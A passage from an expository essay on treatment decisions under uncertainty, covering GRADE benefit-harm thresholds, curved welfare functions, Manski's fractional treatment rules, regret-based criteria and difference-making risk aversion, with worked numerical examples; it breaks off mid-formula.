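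This assumes that the government spreads the cost thinly and that the programme's results are unrelated to people's other income. A programme that overspends during a recession is a worse risk than one that overspends at random. The argument also works better for money than for illness, because a government can split a $10 million loss among a million people but can't split a death. Arrow and Lind's argument therefore supports treating welfare as linear in a programme's financial costs, but treating it as linear in cases needs a separate argument, such as Harsanyi's.

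### Weighted absolute effects in guidelines

Some guideline methods already multiply absolute effects by the importance of each outcome. Many guideline panels assess evidence and make recommendations using GRADE, a system in which they judge whether each benefit and harm is trivial, small, moderate or large. Until recently, GRADE had no general numerical thresholds for these labels.

In *Defining decision thresholds for judgments on health benefits and harms*, Morgano, Mbuagbaw and colleagues (2022) set out a plan to estimate these thresholds from a survey. Participants would see descriptions of outcomes ranging from mild nausea to death, each with a value between 0 for death and 1 for perfect health. They would say what range of absolute risk differences they considered small or moderate. The researchers would multiply each risk difference by 1 minus the outcome's value, which is the value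 of averting one case.

The survey protocol called for 1,406 respondents, but Morgano, Wiercioch and colleagues (2025), reporting the results under the same title, randomised only 409, of whom 288 rated at least one scenario. The thresholds did separate the four labels, and the ratings appeared to be related to the absolute effect and the outcome's value taken together. Since the scenarios also showed relative effects, the survey can't establish that respondents ignored them.

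GRADE adopted the approach as official guidance in late 2025. Wiercioch, Morgano and colleagues (2025), in *Using Thresholds for Judgments on Health Benefits and Harms in Decision Making*, let panels calculate thresholds from the survey results, ask decision-makers for them directly, or combine both methods. Suzumura, Jahn and colleagues (2026), in *Decision thresholds for benefit-risk judgments*, give the equations, where d is an outcome's disutility, or 1 minus its utility:

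Trivial/small = 0.073 − 0.061 × d

Small/moderate = 0.180 − 0.146 × d

Moderate/large = 0.338 − 0.271 × d

They apply these to two effects of 70 events per 1,000 people. For deep vein thrombosis, a clot usually in the leg, d is 0.42 and the thresholds are 47, 119 and 224 per 1,000, so a reduction of 70 is a small benefit. For bleeding inside the skull, d is 0.88 and the thresholds are 19, 52 and 100, so an increase of 70 is a moderate harm. The baseline risk doesn't affect either label.

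These thresholds don't quite follow from linear welfare, under which an outcome half as bad should need an effect twice as large. Preventing 65 cases per 1,000 of an outcome with a disutility of 0.2 counts as a small benefit, because the threshold at that disutility is 61. Preventing 35 cases per 1,000 of an outcome with a disutility of 0.6 counts as trivial, because the threshold there is 36. Multiplying cases by disutility gives 13 and 21 per 1,000, so the benefit classed as trivial is worth more.

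The label "trivial or none" is especially misleading for death, whose disutility is 1. GRADE's equations put the threshold for a small effect at 12 deaths per 1,000 people. A treatment that cut the risk of death from 2% to 1% would save 100 lives among 10,000 people, yet its effect would be rated trivial or none. Simvastatin's 18 fewer deaths per 1,000 would be rated a small benefit. Suzumura and colleagues caution that the coefficients come from hypothetical scenarios and don't replace the panel's judgement, which would be needed here.

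The labels also leave panels to weigh benefits against harms themselves. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Guideline Development Processes*, complain that panels still do this largely by intuition. Hozo, Guyatt and Djulbegovic (2025), in *Converting Evidence‐Based Summary of Findings Evidence Tables*, instead weight the rate of each outcome by how bad it is relative to death and add the results. They can derive the weights from the smallest effect on each outcome that a panel would act on. If the panel would act to prevent as few as 1 death or 3 clots per 1,000 people, a clot counts a third as much as a death, as it should when welfare is proportional to cases averted.

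One example compares stopping anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots, with continuing them indefinitely in patients who have had a clot without an obvious cause. Death has a weight of 1, major bleeding 0.35, a clot in the lungs 0.30 and a deep vein thrombosis 0.25. Stopping is worse by 0.019 on this weighted scale (uncertainty interval 0.011 to 0.027), equivalent to about 19 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. With these weights, the result depends only on the differences in event rates between stopping and continuing.

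Hozo and colleagues then convert the result into QALYs, and the baseline matters again. They add the weighted event rate to the patient's background death rate and divide 1 by the total, which assumes the rates stay constant for life. For a 60-year-old man, continuing the drugs gives 16.6 QALYs and stopping gives 12.63, which implies total annual rates of about 0.060 and 0.079. If the rates were 0.100 and 0.119, they would still differ by 0.019, but continuing would add only about 1.6 QALYs instead of about 4. Hozo and colleagues acknowledge that the unusually low death rate from the disease may have inflated their estimate of the gain.

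## Welfare that is curved in the number of cases

For some planners, each additional case is worse than the last, because hospitals fill up or too many nurses are ill at once. Welfare is then curved in the number of cases, and the risk difference may not give the planner enough information.

### A planner who knows both risks

Suppose the harm of a disease equals the square of the share of people who catch it, and a prevention programme has a separate cost of 0.001 in the same units. The planner knows both risks, so nothing is uncertain. The programme's benefit is:

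p0² − p1² = (p0 − p1) × (p0 + p1)

| Risk | Harm without the programme | Harm with it | Benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 1% | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | −0.0007 |
| 50% to 49% | 0.2500 | 0.2401 | 0.0099 | +0.0089 |

The planner should reject the programme if it cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, and fund it if it cuts the risk from 50% to 49%. The risk difference is one percentage point in both cases, but the formula multiplies it by the sum of the two risks, which is 0.03 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. The programme breaks even if it cuts the risk from 5.5% to 4.5%, where the sum is 0.10.

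This curvature isn't risk aversion, because there is no gamble. Someone who hopes to eliminate the disease might have a function that curves the other way, and would value the cut from 2% to 1% more than an equal cut from a higher risk.

The baseline that matters is the total number of cases among everyone the curve covers. In the earlier example of three groups of 10,000 people, with risks of 2%, 20% and 50%, 7,200 of the 30,000 people (24%) fall ill without treatment. Averting 100 cases lowers this share to about 23.7%. If the planner squares the overall share, this is worth 0.0016 whether the cases come from the low-risk group or the high-risk group. If the groups instead live in separate regions with their own hospitals, and the planner squares the share in each region, averting 100 cases is worth 0.0003 in the low-risk region and 0.0099 in the high-risk one.

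Manski (2005), in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, describes when the curve makes no difference. His planner scores each option by the average outcome in the population, after subtracting costs, and welfare is an increasing function f of that score. If the planner knows the scores, the option with the highest score also has the highest welfare, whatever the shape of f. Economists had therefore assumed for convenience that f was linear, and Manski knew of no earlier work that used a curved f.

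Suppose we count the prevention programme's cost as equivalent to an extra 0.1% of people falling ill. The programme then lowers the score from 2% to 1.1% in one population and from 50% to 49.1% in the other. Squaring two positive numbers doesn't change which is smaller, so the planner should fund the programme in both. The rule is to treat if p0 − p1 exceeds 0.001, whatever the baseline risk.

Whether the baseline matters therefore depends on whether side effects and spending belong inside the curved welfare function or outside it. Side effects that put people in the same hospital beds belong inside it, while money from general taxation may belong outside it if the planner values a dollar the same however many people are ill.

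### Luck and shared uncertainty

Even a planner who knows both risks can't know exactly how many people will fall ill, because luck still plays a part. If N people each have a risk p and their cases are independent, the expected value of the squared share is:

p² + p × (1 − p) / N

The second term comes from luck in how many people fall ill. At a risk of 50%, it adds 0.025 to the expected harm in a group of 10 people, 0.00025 in a group of 1,000, and almost nothing in a population of a million. In a large population, good and bad luck nearly cancel out, so a planner can treat the share who fall ill as equal to the risk.

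With only one person, the formula gives p² + p − p², which is p. This is linear in p, so the risk difference is enough, as it was for a single patient with two possible outcomes.

Now suppose that everyone has the same risk, which is equally likely to be 40% or 60%. In a large population the expected harm is the average of 0.16 and 0.36, which is 0.26, compared with 0.25 for a risk known to be 50%. The extra 0.01 does not shrink as the population grows, because the same uncertainty applies to everyone. Cutting a known risk from 50% to 49% would reduce harm by about the same amount.

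Uncertainty about a new treatment is usually shared across patients. If a trial overestimated a drug's effect, giving the drug to ten times as many people makes the total shortfall ten times as large. A larger trial would reduce uncertainty about the total benefit, and so would giving people different treatments.

### X-pox

Manski illustrates the case for giving people different treatments with an imaginary new virus, x-pox, that is sweeping the world. There are two possible treatments, a and b, and nobody can have both. Under one hypothesis, everyone who gets treatment a survives and everyone else dies. Under the other, everyone who gets treatment b survives and everyone else dies. Experts agree that the first hypothesis has a probability of 0.3 and the second has a probability of 0.7.

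If a fraction z of the population gets b and the rest get a, the share who survive is z with probability 0.7 and 1 − z with probability 0.3. A planner whose welfare is linear in the survival rate maximises:

0.7 × z + 0.3 × (1 − z)

This rises with z, so everyone should get b, which means a 30% chance that humanity dies out. A planner whose welfare is the logarithm of the survival rate maximises:

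0.7 × log(z) + 0.3 × log(1 − z)

The maximum is where 0.7/z equals 0.3/(1 − z), so 70% of people should get b and 30% should get a. At least 30% then survive, whichever hypothesis is correct.

The log function is one possible choice. Manski says he would probably want a function that falls without limit as the survival rate s approaches zero, and mentions −1/s² as one with more curvature than the log. With that function, about 57% of people should get b.

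No individual can hedge in this way, because each person gets one treatment and lives or dies. Manski notes that if people chose for themselves, they would all choose b. So a planner with log welfare can't leave the decision to patients.

Hedging also lowers average survival, from 70% if everyone gets b to 58% if 70% of people do. If a lottery decides who gets which treatment, each person's chance of survival is also 58%, so people who care only about their own survival would all prefer that everyone got b. A planner who hedges must therefore reject the Pareto condition in Harsanyi's theorem. Avoiding extinction is an unusually good reason to reject it, but the case for doing so is much weaker when the risk is only that a new drug is slightly worse than the one it replaces.

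Manski also considers the objection that it is unfair to give identical patients different treatments. He replies that they are still treated equally if they all have the same probability of getting each treatment, and that democracies already accept this kind of equality in jury service, random drug tests and clinical trials. He adds that a fractional rule could make political compromise easier, and that giving people different treatments now can show which one works better.

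If everyone had to get the same treatment, the curvature of the welfare function wouldn't matter in the x-pox case. Either treatment would lead to universal survival or extinction, and b has the higher chance of universal survival, so b is better under every increasing welfare function. In general, one option is at least as good as another under every increasing welfare function exactly when it is at least as likely to reach each level of success. Manski and Tetenov (2023) use this theorem to compare decision rules in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*.

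### How many people should get an unproven drug

Usually one treatment is familiar and the other is new. Let s = 1 − p0 be the success rate of the standard treatment, and let d = p0 − p1 be the risk difference, which is uncertain. If a fraction z of patients get the new treatment, the overall success rate is s + z × d.

Suppose d is equally likely to be +0.4 or −0.3, so the new treatment is better by 0.05 on average. A planner with linear welfare should give it to everyone. A planner with log welfare maximises:

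½ × log(s + 0.4 × z) + ½ × log(s − 0.3 × z)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.4 × (s − 0.3 × z) = 0.3 × (s + 0.4 × z), so z = s / 2.4. The planner should give the new treatment to 25% of patients if the standard treatment succeeds in 60% of patients, and to about 15% if it succeeds in 35%.

Knowing every possible value of the risk difference and its probability, as both planners do, is not enough. The baseline also matters because the same drop in the success rate is worse when the rate starts lower. If everyone got the new treatment and it turned out to be worse, the success rate would fall from 60% to 30% in one case and from 35% to 5% in the other. On a log scale, a fall to a seventh of the original rate is much worse than a fall to half.

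Manski proves that if f is smooth and each gain in the success rate adds less welfare than the one before, the planner should give the new treatment to some patients if its average success rate is higher than the standard treatment's, and to none otherwise. In the example, the average difference of +0.05 is therefore enough to show that some patients should get the new treatment, but the planner needs the baseline to work out how many.

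Even a planner who must treat everyone or nobody needs to know the standard success rate, s. Suppose the risk difference, d, is equally likely to be +0.2 or −0.1. With log welfare, treating everyone is better if (s + 0.2) × (s − 0.1) > s², which is true when s is above 20%. The planner should therefore adopt the treatment if s is 30% and reject it if s is 15%.

Manski notes that a planner whose welfare function is linear can usually choose separately for each group of similar patients, but a planner whose function is curved usually can't. With a curved function, the value of a gain in one group depends on how many people in the other groups are doing well.

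### What trial results change

A planner rarely has to rely on a guess like the 50% chance above. *Admissible treatment rules for a risk-averse planner with experimental data on an innovation* (Manski and Tetenov, 2007) studies a planner who knows the standard treatment's success rate from experience and has results from a trial in which N patients got the new treatment. A treatment rule specifies what fraction of the population should get the new treatment for each possible number of successes in the trial. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well for every possible success rate of the new treatment and better for some.

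For linear welfare, a 1956 theorem by Karlin and Rubin shows that the admissible rules are threshold rules. These rules give the new treatment to nobody if the number of successes is below a threshold and to everybody if it is above. The planner can treat a fraction of people only when the number of successes equals the threshold.

Manski and Tetenov extend the analysis to welfare functions that flatten as the success rate rises. The planner should never treat fewer people after a better trial result, but the fraction treated can now rise gradually, at a pace that depends on the curve. The planner can still restrict the choice to threshold rules if f′(x) × x/(1 − x) never falls as x rises, where f′(x) is the slope of the welfare function at success rate x. The log function meets this condition, because its slope is 1/x and the product is 1/(1 − x). The function −1/x² does not, and with it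 the planner may need to treat a fraction of people at up to three consecutive numbers of successes.

Log welfare leads to threshold rules here, although it led to fractions of 25% and 15% above, because those planners had no trial data. Even one trial patient can be enough to make a fraction unnecessary. One of the planners above has a standard treatment that succeeds in 35% of patients, and thinks the new one is equally likely to succeed in 75% or 5%. If one trial patient gets the new treatment and recovers, the probability that 75% is correct rises to 94%, and the planner should give the new treatment to everyone. If the patient doesn't recover, the probability falls to 21%, which brings the new treatment's average success rate below 35%, so nobody should get it.

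With stronger curvature, a planner with trial data may still need to give the new treatment to only a fraction of patients. Manski and Tetenov show that some threshold rules are then inadmissible. They also consider a planner who minimises maximum regret. Regret is the welfare lost by not making the choice that would be best with full knowledge, averaged over the trial's possible results. If welfare is −exp(1/s) and the planner can't rule out success rates close to zero, the planner should never give the new treatment to everyone, however large the trial and however good its results.

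Milder curves have little practical effect. Manski and Tetenov calculated the minimax-regret rule, which minimises the greatest regret, for standard success rates of 25% and 75%. Switching from linear to log welfare barely moved the threshold, even for success rates as low as 1%. They conclude that the effect depends on how strongly the welfare function curves. They don't say how much curvature a planner should use, since that depends on the context.

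They also compare these rules with the usual practice of adopting a treatment only if it passes a statistical test at the 5% level. Although this practice favours the standard treatment, as a cautious planner might, its greatest regret in trials with more than ten patients was typically about five times that of the minimax-regret rule, under both linear and log welfare. The test limits how often the planner adopts a treatment that is no better than the standard one, but it doesn't take into account how much welfare is lost when the planner chooses wrongly.

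### Functions that make the baseline irrelevant

A planner can ignore the baseline under some welfare functions, including the linear one, even when the treatment's effect is uncertain. In the linear case, the average of s + z × d is s + z × (the average of d), and s is the same for every z, so it doesn't affect which z is best.

The exponential function f(x) = −exp(−a × x) is another, where a positive number a measures how cautious the planner is about the total success rate. For this function:

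E[f(s + z × d)] = exp(−a × s) × E[−exp(−a × z × d)]

Here E means the average over the possible values of d. The baseline s appears only in the factor exp(−a × s), which is positive and doesn't depend on z, so it doesn't affect which z is best. If a is 2 and d is equally likely to be +0.4 or −0.3, the planner should give the new treatment to about 21% of patients, whether the standard treatment succeeds in 60% of patients or 35%.

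No other increasing, smooth function has this property. To see why, suppose the possible differences are small or the planner is very cautious, so that z × d is always small. Expanding f around s gives the best fraction as approximately:

z ≈ E[d] / (A(s) × E[d²]), where A(s) = −f″(s) / f′(s)

A(s) is the proportional rate at which the slope of the welfare function f falls as s rises. For the log function, A(s) is 1/s, so the formula gives 24% and 14%, close to the exact answers of 25% and 15%. For the baseline never to matter, A(s) must be constant. The slope f′ then falls by the same proportion with each equal step in s, so f is exponential, or linear if the constant is zero.

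Economists usually trace this result to a 1964 paper by John Pratt on risk aversion over wealth, and *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) extends it to choices that involve several risks at once. In *Monotone Additive Statistics*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) give a proof that also covers uncertain baselines. They consider people who choose between gambles by maximising the expected value of an increasing utility function. If adding a known amount to both options never changes a person's choice, the function must be linear or exponential. The same is true if adding an independent gamble with an average of zero to both options never changes the choice. For a planner, the known amount is a known baseline, and the independent gamble is uncertainty about the baseline that is independent of the treatment's effect.

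Independence is strictly required. Suppose the exponential function still has a equal to 2, and the baseline is equally likely to be 60% or 35%.

| How the effect is related to the baseline | Fraction to treat |
|---|---|
| Independent | 21% |
| +0.4 if the baseline is 35%, −0.3 if it is 60% | 56% |
| +0.4 if the baseline is 60%, −0.3 if it is 35% | 0% |

The planner should treat the most people if the drug helps when the standard treatment is doing badly, because the drug then works like insurance. If it helps only when the standard treatment is doing well, its gains are worth less, and it does harm when additional losses matter most. A planner who knew the probabilities of each baseline and each effect, but not how the two were related, could not tell whether to treat 56% of people or none.

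The risk difference often varies with the baseline risk, p0. If a treatment has a constant risk ratio, for example, the risk difference is larger when p0 is higher. A planner who is uncertain about p0 can't then assume that the risk difference is independent of it. With linear welfare the relationship doesn't matter, and the planner should treat everyone in all three rows of the table.

With an exponential welfare function, the risk difference is enough only if costs are also inside the exponential. Suppose a is still 2 and a programme certain to raise the success rate by one point has a cost of 0.005 that is subtracted from welfare separately. The programme adds 0.0073 to welfare if the rate starts at 50% but only 0.0028 if it starts at 98%, so the planner should fund it only in the first case. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* has a similar result for a model that combines an exponential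 term with a linear one, where the starting probabilities stay in the formula unless the decision-maker is risk-neutral.

Planners who don't maximise an expected value have more options. Mu and colleagues mention the median as an example, since adding a known amount to every possible result raises the median by the same amount. Burgh and Melo (2026), in *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects*, require the measures their planner uses to have this property, called translation invariance. The exponential measure and the average welfare of the worst-off fraction of the population have it, but the family of functions that includes the log does not. Their planner is concerned about differences in welfare between groups rather than uncertainty about a treatment, so adding the same amount to everyone doesn't change the decision, but adding more to one group than another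 may.

Mu and colleagues conclude that when an organisation's departments make separate decisions about unrelated risks, their choices can combine into a result that is worse at every level of probability than one they rejected. To rule this out, the departments must share the same attitude to risk, and that attitude must belong to the family of translation-invariant measures that the paper describes. For planners who maximise expected welfare, only a linear welfare function or a shared exponential one meets this condition. A health ministry with log welfare over all cases should therefore not let its cancer and malaria offices apply the log function separately, because each office's cases are part of the other's baseline.

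### Rules based on regret and precision

Fractional treatment doesn't always make the baseline relevant. If welfare is linear and a fraction z of people get the new treatment, the planner's regret is d × (1 − z) if the treatment is better and |d| × z if it is worse. Neither formula contains the baseline. If d could be either +0.4 or −0.3, the planner minimizes the greatest regret by setting 0.4 × (1 − z) equal to 0.3 × z, which means treating 57% of people at any baseline. Manski shows that the answer changes with log welfare, because regret is then the difference between two logarithms that both depend on the baseline.

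Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, keep welfare linear but minimise the average of a curved function of regret, such as its square, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. They show that for a wide class of such functions, any rule that always treats either everyone or nobody does worse than some rule that can treat part of the population. In one example, a trial has 100 successes, each worth +1, and 99 failures, each worth −1, while the standard treatment is worth 0. A planner who goes by the average outcome would treat everyone, but would treat nobody if one success had been a failure. Under the paper's rule, that change lowers the share treated only from 54% to 46%.

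A planner who uses the fractional rule accepts more small losses to avoid large ones, which raises average regret. Kitagawa and colleagues simulated a planner who sees one noisy observation of a treatment that is in fact better by 1. Treating everyone whenever the observation was positive led to the worst possible regret, 1, in about 16% of simulations, and average regret was 0.16. Under the fractional rule, regret exceeded 0.95 in only 1.4% of simulations, but average regret was 0.21.

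These criteria give very different answers to the same problem. In each row below, the risk difference is either +0.4 or −0.3, and the planner has no trial data. The criteria that use probabilities assign a probability of one half to each value.

| Planner's aim | Fraction treated if the standard success rate is 60% | Fraction treated if it is 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average linear welfare | 100% | 100% |
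| Highest average log welfare | 25% | 15% |
| Highest average exponential welfare (a = 2) | 21% | 21% |
| Smallest possible worst regret, linear welfare | 57% | 57% |
| Smallest possible worst regret, log welfare | 44% | 38% |
| Smallest average squared regret, linear welfare | 64% | 64% |

Only the two rows with log welfare depend on the baseline. A planner can therefore be cautious enough to treat only a fraction of people and still need to know just the possible risk differences and, for some aims, their probabilities.

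*Leave No One Undermined* (2025) applies regret aversion to a planner who can only target broad groups, in which the treatment may help some people and harm others. If the treatment raised the success rate by 0.4 in half of a group and lowered it by 0.3 in the other half, a planner who minimized the average squared regret should again treat 64% of the group. This fraction is a compromise between the people helped and the people harmed, whom the planner can't tell apart, so it would remain even if the planner knew both effects exactly.

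More data may not show whether a treatment works, for example when a ministry has trials only from other countries. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) prove that in a broad class of such problems every rule is admissible, so Manski and Tetenov's way of eliminating bad rules no longer works. If the uncertainty is severe enough, there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules. These rules all sometimes leave the recommendation to chance, and they can recommend different policies from the same data. Montiel Olea and colleagues assume linear welfare, which they describe as the default in this research, and name Manski and Tetenov's 2007 paper as an exception.

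Planners may also prefer policies whose effects they can estimate precisely. In *Policy Learning with Confidence*, Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025) subtract a penalty from each policy's estimated welfare that is proportional to the estimate's standard error. They apply this rule to US social programmes, using estimates of each programme's benefit per dollar of net government spending. Among programmes for people over 25, choosing the highest estimate would put the whole budget into employment services with an estimated benefit of $1.39 and a standard error of $1.11.

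Their rule instead gives the largest share to housing vouchers in Chicago, which have an estimated benefit of $0.65 (standard error $0.03), followed by health insurance for single adults, at $1.16 (standard error $0.04). The insurance has almost twice the estimated benefit and is estimated almost as precisely. The rule therefore gives up a lot of expected benefit for precision, and a planner might reasonably wonder why the vouchers should get more.

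Chernozhukov and colleagues allow planners to measure either the total welfare under a policy or its improvement over a control. A planner who penalises uncertainty about the improvement needs only the estimated improvement and its standard error. A planner who penalises uncertainty about the total also needs to know how precisely the baseline is estimated and whether errors in the baseline and the improvement are correlated.

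### What planners need to know

The table lists what a planner for a large population has to know, apart from the costs and the welfare function. "Costs inside" means that the planner counts the costs in the same score as the cases, before applying the curve.

| Welfare function | Situation | What the planner must know |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Risks known or uncertain | Average risk difference |
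| Any increasing function, costs inside | Both risks known | Risk difference |
| Any curve, separate cost | Both risks known | Both risks, for everyone the curve covers |
| Any increasing function, costs inside | Treatment might help and can't do net harm | That fact alone |
| Smooth, with each gain worth less than the one before, costs inside | Effect uncertain, baseline known or independent of it, and the planner is deciding only whether to treat anyone | Whether the average risk difference, net of costs, is positive |
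| Exponential, costs inside | Effect uncertain, baseline known or independent of it | Every possible risk difference and its probability |
| Log or another curve that isn't exponential | Effect uncertain, baseline known | The same, plus the baseline risk |
| Exponential | Baseline uncertain and related to the effect | Every possible pair of risks and its probability |
| Log or another curve that isn't exponential | Effect and baseline both uncertain | Every possible pair of risks and its probability |
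| Linear, smallest possible worst regret | Effect uncertain, with no probabilities | Largest possible gain and largest possible loss |
| Linear, smallest average squared regret | Effect uncertain | Every possible risk difference and its probability |

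## Risk aversion about the difference a decision makes

A planner with log or exponential welfare is risk averse about how many people fall ill. Other planners are risk averse about how many cases their decision prevents, which can lead them to the opposite choice.

Suppose a district of 10,000 people has 200 malaria cases in a dry year and 300 in a wet one, and the two are equally likely. It can afford either bed nets, which avert 100 cases in any year, or spraying, which averts 220 cases in a wet year and none in a dry one.

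| | Dry year | Wet year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with neither | 200 | 300 | 250 |
| Cases with nets | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| Cases with spraying | 200 | 80 | 140 |
| Cases averted by nets | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cases averted by spraying | 0 | 220 | 110 |

A planner who cares about the total number of cases should choose spraying. Both options have a 50% chance of leaving 200 cases, but otherwise nets leave 100 and spraying leaves 80, so spraying is better under any welfare function that falls as cases rise. A planner who maximizes the expected square root of the number of cases averted should choose nets, because that value is 10 for nets and 7.4 for spraying.

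The planner who counts cases averted needs every possible value of the risk difference and the probability of each, but not the baseline, because the 200 and 300 cases don't affect those scores. Nets are certain to cut the risk by 1 percentage point, and spraying has an even chance of cutting it by 2.2 points or not at all. The average risk difference isn't enough, because it favours spraying, while this planner prefers nets.

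The planner who cares about the total needs the baseline. If every year had 300 cases and the harm were the square of the number of cases, nets would be better, because the harm would be 200² = 40,000 with nets and would average (300² + 80²)/2 = 48,200 with the other programme. The two planners always agree if they use the same exponential function and the baseline is independent of the programmes' effects.

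### Donors who want to make a difference

Philosophers have studied this attitude mainly in people who give to charity. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) defines the difference a person makes as how much better the outcome is if they act than if they do nothing. Someone with "difference-making risk aversion" prefers a certain difference to an uncertain one with the same average.

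Their first example is a donor, Mustafa, who has $1,000 and is choosing between a charity that distributes bed nets and one that treats children for parasitic worms. He thinks that the first does slightly more good on average and that each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. Giving everything to the first charity does the most good on average, but splitting the money lowers the chance of achieving nothing from 50% to 25% if the charities' chances are independent.

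Many donors explain splitting their money as ordinary caution, like an investor's. Greaves and colleagues argue that this explanation works only if the donor is averse to risk in the difference they make. Mustafa's $1,000 hardly changes the total amount of good in the world, and any smooth utility curve is almost straight over so small a range, so aversion to risk about the total gives him no comparable reason to split.

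The malaria example follows another of their cases, which they use to argue that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence. A weaker spray that averted only 200 cases in a wet year would leave 200 cases in a dry year and 100 in a wet one, while nets leave 100 and 200. Both options give the same chances of 100 and 200 cases, so someone who cares only about how many people fall ill should be indifferent between them. The real spray does better than the weaker one in wet years and equally well in dry years, so it must also be better than nets.

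If everyone in the district is equally exposed, each resident's risk is 1.4% with spraying and 1.5% with nets, so the planner's caution benefits no resident. The conflict can be severe, since the planner with the square-root function would choose nets even if spraying eliminated malaria in wet years.

Difference-making has an odd result even without uncertainty. Greaves and colleagues imagine Jon, who can help after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, he will save 6 people and 14 will die. If it is mild, he will save 2 and 1 will die. If he wants to make the biggest difference, he should hope that it is severe. Greaves and colleagues accept that this wish is fairly harmless, because Jon can't choose the severity and should help in either case.

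### Whose difference counts

When people are cautious about the difference they each make, they can also leave the group worse off than necessary. In another of the paper's examples, two donors, Rio and Renzo, each choose between a safe project and a risky one. A safe project saves 2 lives but also does some harm, which we can count as equivalent to half a life. A risky project saves 4 lives or none, and if both donors choose risky projects, exactly one will succeed.

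With a square-root function, a safe project scores 1.22 and a risky one scores 1. Both donors therefore choose safe projects and together do as much good as saving 3 lives, although two risky projects would certainly have saved 4. Greaves and colleagues prove that people who share the same probabilities and utility function over outcomes always have at least one stable combination of choices that no other combination is certain to beat.

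This argument is weaker than the one about spraying. Greaves and colleagues also describe two people who care only about the total number of lives saved, but who together reach a worse result because one is more risk-averse than the other. So a bad joint result doesn't prove that anyone lacks benevolence, and they concede that the argument isn't conclusive.

Rio and Renzo would choose the risky projects if they were cautious about the lives they saved together. But Greaves and colleagues ask why the relevant group should be those two donors and not everyone. The same question arises in a health service. Suppose 100 districts, whose results are independent, must each choose between a programme that averts 100 cases for certain and one with an even chance of averting 220 or none.

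The same evidence and the same square-root function can lead to different decisions for district and national totals. If each district's officer applies the function to that district's cases averted, all 100 choose the certain programme and avert 10,000 cases in total. If the ministry applies it to the national total, it chooses the uncertain programme everywhere, which averts 11,000 cases on average, with only about an 18% chance of averting fewer than 10,000.

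Counting the difference a larger group makes doesn't solve the problem with nets and spraying. The uncertainty there comes from the weather, not from other people's choices, so a cautious planner would prefer nets even if the group were all of humanity.

### Repairs and defences

One way to repair difference-making is to compare the best results with each other and the worst with each other, whichever year they occur in. Without a programme, the best result is 200 cases and the worst is 300. Nets leave 100 cases at best and 200 at worst, so they are credited with averting 100 in both comparisons. Spraying leaves 80 at best and 200 at worst, so it is credited with averting 120 and 100 and ranks above nets. But the 120 is the difference between a dry year without spraying and a wet year with it, so spraying doesn't avert 120 cases in either year. The planner also needs the baseline again.

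The planner's choice can also depend on which policy the district already uses. Suppose the planner measures every difference from the current policy and gives a case caused one and a half times the weight of a case averted. If the district already sprays, switching to nets would avert 100 cases in a dry year and cause 120 in a wet one, so the planner keeps spraying. If the district already uses nets, switching to spraying would cause 100 cases in a dry year and avert 120 in a wet one, so the planner keeps the nets. The planner could avoid this by comparing every option with every other, but then adding a third option could change how the first two rank.

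One can also defend difference-making as valuable in itself. Greaves and colleagues suspect that many donors want their lives to be meaningful. They find this motive incoherent if that meaning is supposed to come from benevolence, since a benevolent person would choose differently. But people also object when others take long shots. If a philanthropist moved millions from malnourished children to farmed insects despite thinking insects had only a 1% chance of being sentient, many onlookers would call it a reckless waste, even though the meaning of their own lives wouldn't be at stake.

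That suggests the attitude isn't only vanity, but it doesn't show that making a difference is worth extra cases of malaria. Greaves and colleagues claim only that the attitude isn't pure benevolence, and leave open whether it is wrong. A private donor may be entitled to it, but it is harder to justify in a ministry, which spends public money to protect the public's health.

### People helped and people harmed

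For a single patient, the number of cases averted can be 1, 0 or −1. It is −1 if the patient would have stayed well without treatment but falls ill with it. A doctor who is cautious about the difference treatment makes therefore has three possible results to consider, even though the patient will be either ill or well.

The same is true of each person in a population. Let b be the share of people whom treatment helps, meaning that they would be ill without it and well with it. Let h be the share it harms, who would be well without it and ill with it. Everyone else would be ill either way or well either way. Then:

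p0 = (share ill either way) + b

p1 = (share ill either way) + h

p0 − p1 = b − h

The risk difference is the share of people the treatment helps (b) minus the share it harms (h). A trial measures the risk without treatment (p0) and with treatment (p1), but not b or h, because nobody is both treated and untreated.

The two risks do limit h. Everyone whom treatment harms is ill with it, so h can't exceed p1. They would all have been well without it, so h can't exceed 1 − p0 either. And since b = p0 − p1 + h can't be negative, h must be at least p1 − p0. Together:

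max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ h ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

Every value in this range is possible, because each gives shares of people helped, harmed, ill either way and well either way that are at least zero and add up to 1.

| Risk | Share harmed | Share helped |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 49% | 0% to 49% | 1% to 50% |
| 2% to 1% | 0% to 1% | 1% to 2% |
| 14.7% to 12.9% (deaths, simvastatin) | 0% to 12.9% | 1.8% to 14.7% |

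The risk difference is one percentage point in the first two rows, but the treatment could harm almost half the population in the first and at most one person in a hundred in the second. These are upper limits, not estimates. The trial's death rates alone can't rule out that simvastatin kills 12.9% of the people who take it and saves 14.7%, though nobody thinks it does.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that even unlimited data can't determine h unless, within almost every group of people with the same recorded characteristics, the risk with treatment or the risk without it is 0% or 100%. But recorded characteristics can narrow the range of possible values for h, because the limits apply to each group separately. Suppose the population whose risk falls from 50% to 49% consists of two equal groups, one whose risk falls from 98% to 97% and one from 2% to 1%. Treatment can harm at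 most 2% of the first group and 1% of the second, so at most 1.5% of the population.

### Giving extra weight to harm

The harmed share matters only to someone who thinks that causing a case is worse than failing to prevent one. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, give the medical principle "do no harm" as an example of this view. Suppose that averting a case is worth v, causing one is (1 + λ) times as bad, and treatment costs c per person. The value of treating a person is then:

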